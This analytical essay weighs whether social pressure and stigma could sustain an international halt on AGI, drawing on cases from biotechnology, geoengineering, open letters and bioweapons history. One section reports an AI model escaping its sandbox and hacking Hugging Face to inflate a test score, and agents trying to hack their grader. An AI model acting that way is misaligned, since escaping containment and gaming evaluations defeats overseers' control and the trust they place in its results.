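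This counts against the idea that colleagues will report work they think is evil. Mello disapproved, but he kept his distance and the experiment continued. Scientists had no clear duty to report He and no obvious office to report him to. A treaty could create both, and the MIRI draft's protection for whistleblowers is meant to encourage reporting. The habit of treating a colleague's project as his own business would be harder to change. Even a year after the announcement, MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) found that American researchers and universities had given incomplete or equivocal accounts of their involvement.

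The norm was also less clear than it looked. In 2017, a committee of the American national academies had said that trials of heritable editing might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight. He cited the committee's report to defend his work, although he met few of its conditions. A scientist who wants to go ahead can read "not until it is safe" as permission once he has persuaded himself that it is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence sets a similar condition, but the builder would not be the one to judge whether it had been met.

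A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and gave two of his collaborators lighter sentences. China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment since. The punishment may therefore have strengthened the norm, which was possible because the harm was limited to three children. The harm from the first violation of a halt on AGI might not be so limited, so the halt could not rely on punishment to strengthen it afterwards.

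By 2025, several companies were openly raising money to develop the kind of embryo editing that He had gone to prison for. Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of the start-up Preventive, told Michigan Public (2025) that the field had been "burying our head in the sand" because the subject was too controversial. Harrington said he would concentrate on preventing disease. Chase Denecke, the head of another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, talked about expanding people's ideas of what biotechnology is good for.

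Preventive has raised about $30 million, and its backers include Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Business Standard (2025) reports that the company promises not to start human trials until it has shown that the procedure is safe. American law blocks such trials, so Preventive has been looking at other places, including the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal according to a reporter interviewed by KQED.

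Two of its competitors have closed. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics shut in March 2026, according to a post by its co-founder cited in Undark (2026). The Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of embryo editing, summarizes press reports that attribute the closures to money problems and internal conflict.

It is hard to say how far stigma contributed. Disapproval may have deterred investors, but so may the lack of a legal market in the United States, and many start-ups fail without facing any disapproval. Preventive's $30 million shows that a company in a disreputable field needs only a few willing investors. Enthusiasts for the technology also now have their own community. One of them predicted that historians would remember a recent conference in California as the moment when humans took control of their own evolution. People with such views are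 unlikely to care much about a university ethics board's opinion.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. The most discussed method is to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. A group at Harvard planned a small experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon about 20 kilometres up would release roughly a kilogram of mineral dust and measure how it behaved. This was far too little to affect the climate, but critics objected because they feared that research would make the technology respectable, weaken the effort to cut emissions, and leave a few rich countries in control of the world's weather.

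In 2021, the group wanted to test its balloon and instruments in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, as did Swedish environmental groups. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew, and Harvard's own advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted the public. The flight never took place, and Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024.

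Other critics opposed the whole field. In January 2022, a group of academics proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering, and several hundred of their colleagues have signed an open letter in support. Under the proposal, governments would keep national funding agencies from supporting the technology's development, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents and promise never to deploy it. Of these four cases, this campaign most resembles the one for an AGI treaty, since it tries to cut off money and respectability before the technology exists. No non-use treaty has followed, and in 2025 a British government agency, ARIA, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments.

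Private companies also went ahead. Make Sunsets, a start-up with two founders, began in 2022 by releasing balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide in Mexico. It sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to pay for more releases. When the Mexican government said it would prohibit such experiments, the company launched from the United States. Stardust is larger and more serious, and its founders include former Israeli government physicists. It is developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million in October 2025, and hopes that governments will eventually pay for its system.

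The Harvard group published its plans, answered to an advisory committee and stopped when the committee told it to. Make Sunsets did not ask anyone for permission, and critics have faulted Stardust for its secrecy. The pressure therefore stopped the team that was easiest to hold to account, which supports the worry that stigma drives the more careful people out of a field first.

However, the companies have not shown that they could evade a ban on actual deployment. The two founders of Make Sunsets can defy the norm indefinitely without doing what it is meant to prevent, because sulphur dioxide from a few balloons has no measurable effect on temperature. Real cooling would take a fleet of high-flying aircraft working for decades, which any large air force could see and stop.

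### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but living things use only one. Mirror bacteria would be built entirely from the reversed forms. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that immune systems and natural predators evolved to recognise ordinary bacteria and might miss mirror ones. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment, and protecting every species at risk would probably be impossible.

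For years, a few biologists saw making mirror life as an interesting long-term goal. The essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* explains that most of those who thought about the risk assumed mirror life would be harmless because it would hardly interact with ordinary life. According to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, enthusiasm faded once synthetic biologists discussed their plans with scientists in other fields. In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries published a warning in *Science*. They urged that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary.

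Some of the signatories had worked towards mirror life before they decided against it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they do not believe anyone is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria. Several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay for such work, or have told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling it.

Official bodies have mostly held meetings and published advice, none of which amounts to a binding international ban. The US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which some of the scientists behind the warning have continued the discussion. WHO published its guidance in February 2026. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with China from the start, and argues that an agreement among allies alone could provoke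 the competition it was meant to prevent.

This is the most encouraging of the four cases for supporters of a halt. The people best placed to do the work warned against it themselves, and they appear to have changed their minds because of an argument about risk, without anyone having to shame them. They also acted before companies had invested heavily or many scientists had built careers on the goal.

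The funders who refuse to support mirror life research are also giving up very little. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits beyond scientific curiosity, because chemists could probably make enough mirror molecules for medicine without creating a living organism. It estimates that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away and would require large investments. *Biological risk from the mirror world* calls the field minor and not heavily funded.

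Refusing to build mirror life will become harder as scientists get closer to being able to do it. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reports. Scientists also have not agreed on which earlier steps to avoid. Mirror molecules have legitimate uses in medicine, but some of the work on them would also help someone build a whole mirror organism. The MIRI draft has the same problem with research that makes AI training more efficient.

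### Where AGI falls

The four cases differ in how much the work costs, who would gain from it, how many people can do it and how easily outsiders can see the result. The entries below are rough judgments. Cloning and embryo editing have separate rows because demand for them is so different.

| Work | Cost | Profit | Military value | Capable people | Visibility of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
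| Embryonic stem cells | Ordinary laboratory budgets | Possible, but distant | None | A handful of laboratories in 1998, many later | High, because scientists publish |
| Human cloning | Moderate; many donors and surrogates | Small | None | Few teams | Low without a DNA test |
| Embryo editing | Moderate | Possibly large | Little or none | Many laboratories and clinics | Low without a DNA test |
| Solar geoengineering | A few thousand dollars for a balloon; billions a year for real cooling | Only if governments pay | Little | Many for a balloon, few for real cooling | High for real cooling |
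| Mirror bacteria | Large | Little | Doubtful, since they could harm the attacker too | Nobody yet | Low at first |
| AGI | Billions at the frontier | Very large | Very large | Thousands or tens of thousands | Data centres are visible, but a finished system can be kept secret |

The high cost of building AGI helps a halt more than any of its other features. He Jiankui needed a small team and willing patients, and Make Sunsets needed balloons. A frontier AI project needs far more people and equipment, although this advantage will shrink if algorithms keep improving.

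The number of people capable of building AGI gives less reason to expect a halt to hold. A few dozen biologists could largely settle among themselves what to do about mirror bacteria. There are too many AI researchers for that, and many already work for companies whose purpose is to build AGI.

The result would also be hard to see. The world learned of He's experiment mainly because he wanted recognition for it. An edited child looks like any other, and a company could finish an AGI and use it internally without telling anyone. Scientists who want credit will usually reveal their work eventually, but someone who wants money or power may have no reason to.

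Profit and military value are the main reasons AGI would be harder to restrain. Stem cell research attracted money from Harvard's donors and a $3 billion bond, though its commercial prospects were much weaker than AI's are now. Armies had little reason to want any of the four technologies, whereas a government might think AGI would decide its next war. Many governments have given up landmines, so restraint is possible even when a technology is militarily useful, but nobody had to overcome military demand in these four cases.

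The table leaves out what the scientists thought, which may matter as much as anything in it. Furman and colleagues expected researchers to work around a funding limit most readily when their field was exciting, other money was available and they disagreed with the reason for the limit. All three were true of embryonic stem cell research. With mirror bacteria, the leading scientists accepted the reason for stopping, and the work appears to have stopped. AI is as exciting as stem cells were and has far more money behind it, but its researchers are divided about the danger. A halt would be much easier to sustain if most of them came to agree with it. If they thought a treaty was foolish, they would probably work around it, as stem cell researchers did with the Bush policy, although criminal penalties would slow the evasion.

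### Restraint or lack of demand?

Supporters of a ban on AGI sometimes cite activities that governments prohibited before anyone did them, such as mining in Antarctica or placing nuclear weapons on the seabed or in orbit. Sceptics reply that hardly anyone wanted to do these things. Submarines already carried nuclear missiles close to their targets and were harder to find than a fixed launcher on the seabed, so militaries gave up little by accepting the seabed ban. On this view, such bans last only as long as the forbidden activity is difficult or useless.

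Scientists show restraint in the full sense when they want to do the work, are able to do it, and hold back because of what others think or might do. SCoPEx fits this best. The Harvard scientists wanted to fly their balloon and could have, but they stopped because other people objected. Their restraint lasted but did not extend to the companies. Embryo editing fits in part. Many laboratories could probably have copied He, and none is known to have done so, but the technique is unsafe enough that even someone who sees nothing wrong with it has a reason to wait. Cloning mainly shows a lack of demand. With mirror bacteria, some scientists gave up something they had wanted to do but were not yet able to do.

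The sceptics are right that none of these cases shows disapproval holding back something as valuable as AGI, but they would be wrong to treat demand as fixed. Biologists who had hoped to make mirror bacteria lost interest when they learned what harm the organisms might do, and alternatives to embryos reduced interest in new embryonic cell lines. Better evidence that AGI would be uncontrollable could lower demand in the same way, because an uncontrollable system is of no use to an investor or a general. Specialised AI could also lower demand if it delivered the medical and scientific benefits people want from AGI.

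A treaty would also reduce demand from investors, and AGI would begin to resemble cloning as a business. But the treaty would not make AGI less useful to an army, and might make it more useful, because a government that broke the halt while others kept it would be the only one with AGI.

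## What has social pressure done to AI development so far?

AI companies and researchers have faced organised disapproval several times since 2018. At first, academics and company staff objected to military work. Later, campaigners asked for a pause in AI development as a whole, and in 2026 many of the companies' own employees asked for a way to slow it down. No treaty backed any of these efforts, so they are a fair guide to what disapproval can do on its own.

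### Two protests over weapons

In February 2018, KAIST, one of South Korea's leading science universities, opened a centre for military uses of AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. In April, more than fifty AI researchers from about thirty countries announced a boycott. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not build weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The president replied that KAIST had no intention of building such weapons. Toby Walsh, the Australian professor who organised the boycott, called it off within a week.

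The boycott closely resembles the academic refusals that treaty supporters hope for, and it worked very quickly. But the boycotters asked for little. KAIST kept the centre and its partner, gave up only something it said it had never planned, and did not have to accept inspections.

Google had a contract for Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In spring 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling their chief executive that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would let the contract lapse the following year, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

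The 2018 protest probably succeeded because Google needed its engineers more than it needed the contract. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but the military still got its system. The Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir, and Maven grew. Google had become less tolerant of protest by 2024, when it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons, less than seven years after making it.

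### Asking everyone to stop

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No frontier company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter was published.

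The letter made a pause respectable to discuss, but it is hard to find anything it stopped. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones, and compares the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Extra time does little good if nobody can use it. But Amodei was running one of the companies the letter asked to stop, and governments might have used the six months even if his researchers could not.

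The same institute asked for much more in October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition, to be lifted only under the two conditions quoted in section 1. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Soon after the launch, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The count on the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* page later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

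The organisers wrote that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. They may well have done so among people who follow the subject. But most signatories had no engineering work, property or financing to withhold from an AI company, so a company could ignore them without immediate consequences.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI model that was being tested broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get a higher score on an internal test. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he thinks a more capable swarm behaving the same way could have caused a catastrophe.

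Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents with its own models. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the two companies made their announcements about a week apart, and both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. The pauses did not cover the development of new models.

On 28 July, within days of the OpenAI incident, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

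This was a cautious request. The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) points out that the signatories wanted the option to slow AI down later and did not ask anyone to do so now. The headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) gave the mistaken impression that staff wanted an immediate slowdown.

The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the letter was only partly an effort by staff to pressure their bosses.

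By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, and the total soon passed 1,200. A copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Almost a quarter of the people on it signed anonymously, even though the request was mild and two of the main employers supported it. Some may have valued their privacy, but others may have expected trouble at work.

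John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In section 2, a treaty played this role. An engineer at OpenAI who privately wanted a slower race could now see that hundreds of named people in her field, including her chief scientist, wanted the means to slow it. But the signatories kept doing their jobs. In Granovetter's terms, they had shown one another that they were worried, and none had yet refused any work.

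### From a resignation to an agreement

On 8 September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, saying the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he gave up his shares in the company to leave and said that people under pressure to race have to cut corners.

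Two of Coxon's former colleagues, both still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. This was unusual, since employees at most companies would expect a legal response if they said such things. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

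Four days later, on Saturday 12 September, the heads of rival companies publicly backed a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later, Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter but had not joined the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path, though the details needed work.

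This looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, but joining it took only praise for an essay. None of the three had to stop a training run or give up a product, and Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

### What they agreed to

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what poorly controlled agents might do. He wanted each company to let in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments to coordinate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in, without waiting for the others.

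He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Altman similarly said that progress would still be rapid but should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and other safety measures have real costs, as Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

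After two months of public argument, Amodei still opposed a halt. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are great, and he said he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

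The new essay went further than the first on regulation, proposing laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. A government that passed all of these laws would still expect companies to reach AGI. The pressure of 2026 moved the companies towards building AGI more carefully.

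### Pressure through hiring

Amodei also describes one way employees' preferences change what companies do. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. When they accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

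The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. A company that loses three of them to a rival for the same reason can estimate the cost of losing another, and may find it cheaper to adopt the practice. This is some evidence from inside the industry for the claim in Section 2 that approval and disapproval matter most for staffing.

The evidence is limited because it comes from the head of the company that benefits, who gives no figures or named examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that candidates who want to work at Anthropic have an incentive to say whatever the company likes to hear, so rivals may get a false impression of what recruits care about. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

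The larger problem for a halt is that these candidates turn down one frontier company and join another, so AI development loses no researchers. Their threat to turn a company down is credible because Anthropic offers them similar research and probably similar pay. Few employers outside the field could match that for a researcher who turned down every frontier company. Relatedly, Amodei concedes that his method works best when Anthropic leads the industry, but that staying in the lead also speeds the industry up.

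Mowshowitz is more critical of this than of the recruits. He argues that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and he considers even its best practices badly inadequate. If he is right, pressure through hiring improves safety a little but also makes AI development as a whole more attractive to conscientious people who might otherwise have stayed away.

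### What the companies did next

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators, at least initially. According to Amodei, embedded evaluators had started work there by November. The original plan was to give them offices, access badges and company laptops so they could observe training as well as test the finished models. Altman called the plan a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord has nothing to do with superintelligence in the sense used here. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of oversight:

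- Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack other systems.
- A separate internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. Its four layers are sensible precautions, and outside auditors could make it harder for a company to hide bad news, but nothing in them slows the companies down. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta even though he had complained in July that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", which suggests that the accord didn't demand much.

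Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that on the day of the signing OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. During Altman's speech at the launch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The warnings failed even though they came from colleagues whose opinions the executives presumably respected.

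The companies could reply, correctly, that pacing was never supposed to stop them from releasing products, but that makes the promise hard to check. An outsider can see whether a company that promised to halt has trained a new model, but checking a promise to slow down requires estimating how fast the company would otherwise have gone. Evaluators inside the company might be able to make that estimate, which is probably the best argument for having them.

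### Investors

If investors stigmatized work on AGI, the stigma should have shown in the autumn of 2026, when the two leading companies needed enormous amounts of money and were saying their product might be catastrophic.

OpenAI postponed its initial public offering. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better while private. Of the decisions that companies linked to pacing that September, this one looked the most expensive, but Basu reports that OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman may also have had other reasons to wait, since a listed company must publish its accounts and answer to shareholders every quarter.

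Anthropic continued to prepare its own sale. According to Basu, the company's leaked prospectus both warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

Anthropic evidently did not expect the warning to deter many investors. Lawyers routinely list even unlikely risks in prospectuses, and many readers probably skipped this one or took it as a sign of how powerful the product was. Some people surely refused to invest on principle, but their refusal affects a company only if too few others invest.

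The two companies' fundraising targets suggest that moral disapproval had not made money scarce for AGI by the autumn of 2026, although a target is weaker evidence than money raised. The targets are also a poor guide to what would happen under a treaty. Investors could expect Anthropic to keep operating legally and to earn them a profit. If governments had agreed to ban its main line of work, the same investors would have had a financial reason to stay away, whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

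### What the public and researchers want

Opinion polls suggest considerable support for strict limits, though the wording matters. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults. About 64% said either that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or that it should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The first of those answers is easy to agree with because it sounds like ordinary caution, and the 64% includes people who would be content with a delay.

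A YouGov poll of about 2,300 British adults in January 2025, for the campaign group ControlAI, found 60% in favour of outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans". ControlAI, like the sponsor of the previous poll, wants a ban. Gallup, which does not, gave about 3,100 Americans a choice in spring 2025 between rules for AI safety and data security, even if they slowed development, and faster development with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules. These respondents accepted slower development, but many of them might oppose a halt.

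Researchers are less supportive of a halt than the public. In a survey of 475 people for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 70% opposed a halt on research aimed at AGI that would last until there is a way to fully control it. The respondents were mostly academics, who had less money at stake than company staff. The sample was small and self-selected, but that alone can't explain such a large gap between researchers and the public.

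The gap matters because a halt depends on researchers more than on anyone else. As Section 3 noted in its comparison with other sciences, a funding limit works badly when scientists disagree with the reason for it, and in early 2025 most of these researchers did disagree. The Hugging Face incident and the letter of July 2026 may have changed some minds, but all of these polls were taken too early to show it.

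None of these polls measured whether students or engineers would turn down a job at an AI company. That would be a better test of stigma than their views on policy, because someone can favour a ban and still take the job if she thinks the work will go ahead anyway. The closest evidence is that thousands of people have joined Anthropic, a company that openly discusses the risk of catastrophe.

Outside the companies, the campaign has broadened. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the campaign group Pause AI. In the autumn, the Center for AI Safety launched a mass campaign fronted by online video makers with more than 300 million subscribers. The campaign warns of human extinction, but its statement on Team Human's *#TeamHuman* page asks for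 "a global slowdown through international agreements", whereas the Statement on Superintelligence had asked for a prohibition.

Universities have put much less visible pressure on AI development than company employees have. Individual professors have signed most of the statements, but the best-known dealings between universities and frontier companies are commercial or cooperative. In 2025, seven years after the KAIST boycott, California State University arranged access to ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students, and Harvard, MIT and Oxford joined a research programme that OpenAI backed with $50 million. That relationship would have to be reversed before a treaty could rely on universities to refuse to cooperate with the companies.

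### The critics, and what the companies answer

Dave Karpf, who studies the political writing of technology executives, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not be trusted with the task. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares.

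Karpf's sharpest criticism concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who sits among Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

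Amodei has a partial answer, since he asked from the start for governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and his November essay proposed this as law. Mowshowitz notes that he also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. It is therefore unfair to say he wants only self-regulation. But until a law passes, Karpf's description fits, because Anthropic let its evaluators in voluntarily and can send them away.

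Amodei wants governments to relax competition law so that frontier companies can agree on limits. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies in one country would then set the speed for everybody, "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest too, but the concern is sound. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products is normally an illegal cartel. Huamani and Chan report that Altman has said OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

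David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing was an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies being regulated. Steven Sinofsky, formerly of Microsoft, had said much the same about the July letter, writing, "They could just stop."

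The companies answer that a company which slows down alone loses its place to one that does not, and *Pacing the Frontier* makes the same point about countries. They are probably right about the incentive, but their answer also shows how little social pressure had achieved. By the evening of 12 September, the leaders of four rival companies had publicly agreed that they should all go more slowly, yet each still had a reason to wait for the others. Sacks's own test proved easy to pass, since he praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" when they signed an accord that set no speed limit.

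### How much did pressure cause?

The companies' change of language had several possible causes, which all arrived within about three months.

The Hugging Face incident was evidence about danger, and it might have moved the companies' leaders even if nobody had disapproved of them. It is one of the two reasons Amodei gives, and Coxon's resignation is not the other. In June, before the incident, Anthropic had already called for a verifiable way to pause, according to The Next Web. A 3,800-word essay with a detailed plan was also probably under way before 8 September. Coxon and the public reaction to him may have affected the essay's timing, and perhaps how quickly the others agreed with it, more than its content.

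Elections and fear of regulation are just as plausible as explanations for the agreement. It came less than two months before the American midterm elections, when data centres were unpopular and some legislators wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. That would still be a kind of social pressure, since legislators were responding to frightened voters, but it would have worked through the threat of law. Executives who fear a law will do what is needed to prevent it, and may stop once the threat has passed.

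Competition could also explain some of the enthusiasm. Karpf says Anthropic was winning the race in September. A shared speed limit can help the leader by making it harder for others to overtake, and those behind can gain if the leader slows down first. Musk and Altman therefore had little to lose by telling Amodei he was right.

Social pressure shows most clearly where people or companies made sacrifices that nobody else had to match. Coxon gave up his shares. Anthropic let in evaluators before any rival did. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some evaluations, though the danger of another break-out may have been reason enough for that. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances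 have sometimes forced its decisions.

The pressure continued in late November. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports new demands to stop the race after Meta's chief warned that superintelligence was arriving. A congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated those companies.

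## What does the difficulty of making a pandemic in secret show?

No treaty backed the pressure on AI companies up to December 2026, but the norm against deliberately spreading disease has had one for half a century, and some supporters of an AGI treaty take that norm as their model. They point out that almost nobody works openly on causing pandemics. Anyone who wanted to would find no course, supervisor, grant or laboratory for the work, and could hardly ask a colleague for help without risking being reported to the police. Having to keep the work secret would slow it further. They argue that if building AGI had the same reputation, the few people who still wanted to do it would mostly fail.

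Critics draw the opposite lesson from the same history. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty against developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, and secretly expanded its own programme. The treaty did not stop a determined state, and a halt on AGI might fail if even one state secretly succeeded in building it.

### Skill that nobody writes down

The best evidence for the supporters comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet programmes. On the Hear This Idea podcast (*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*), she says governments tend to judge biological threats as they judge nuclear ones, by asking who can get the materials. That works for nuclear weapons because bomb-grade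 uranium is scarce. Laboratories everywhere buy biological materials and equipment for ordinary research, yet by her count only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded in developing biological weapons, and even their success was limited.

The other programmes mainly lacked know-how. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing and cannot fully put it into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's clearest example comes from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire so good that Western scientists thought they were lying. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts his method. It required a greased thread, and he greased his by running it behind his ear instead of using animal fat. Even after watching him, the British needed about a year to match his results.

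Weapons work took much longer to learn. When the Soviet Union opened a new institute in the 1970s, the leading civilian virologists it hired still needed about five years of training from experienced weapons scientists. In another case, a Soviet team sent a second institute a sample and 400 pages of instructions. The institute failed for two years, asked the team to come in person, and then needed three more years. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former weapons plant in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough.

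Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a programme's success depends heavily on how managers organise it, and that hiding it restricts the spread of knowledge inside it. Her book of the same name argues that avoiding detection conflicts with producing knowledge. A manager who fears discovery keeps teams apart, so a scientist with a problem may never learn that someone on another team could solve it. He also appoints people he trusts, who may not be good at the job. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and in South Africa a dentist ran one of the programme's facilities because he was loyal to the head of the programme.

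Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewer suggests that the taboo also deters everyone except dictators, corrupt officials and cults, who seldom run good laboratories. This only partly reassures him, because the next group might be well managed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that competent scientists would face the same problems of secrecy. That is probably true, but there have been too few programmes to show how much a good manager could achieve.

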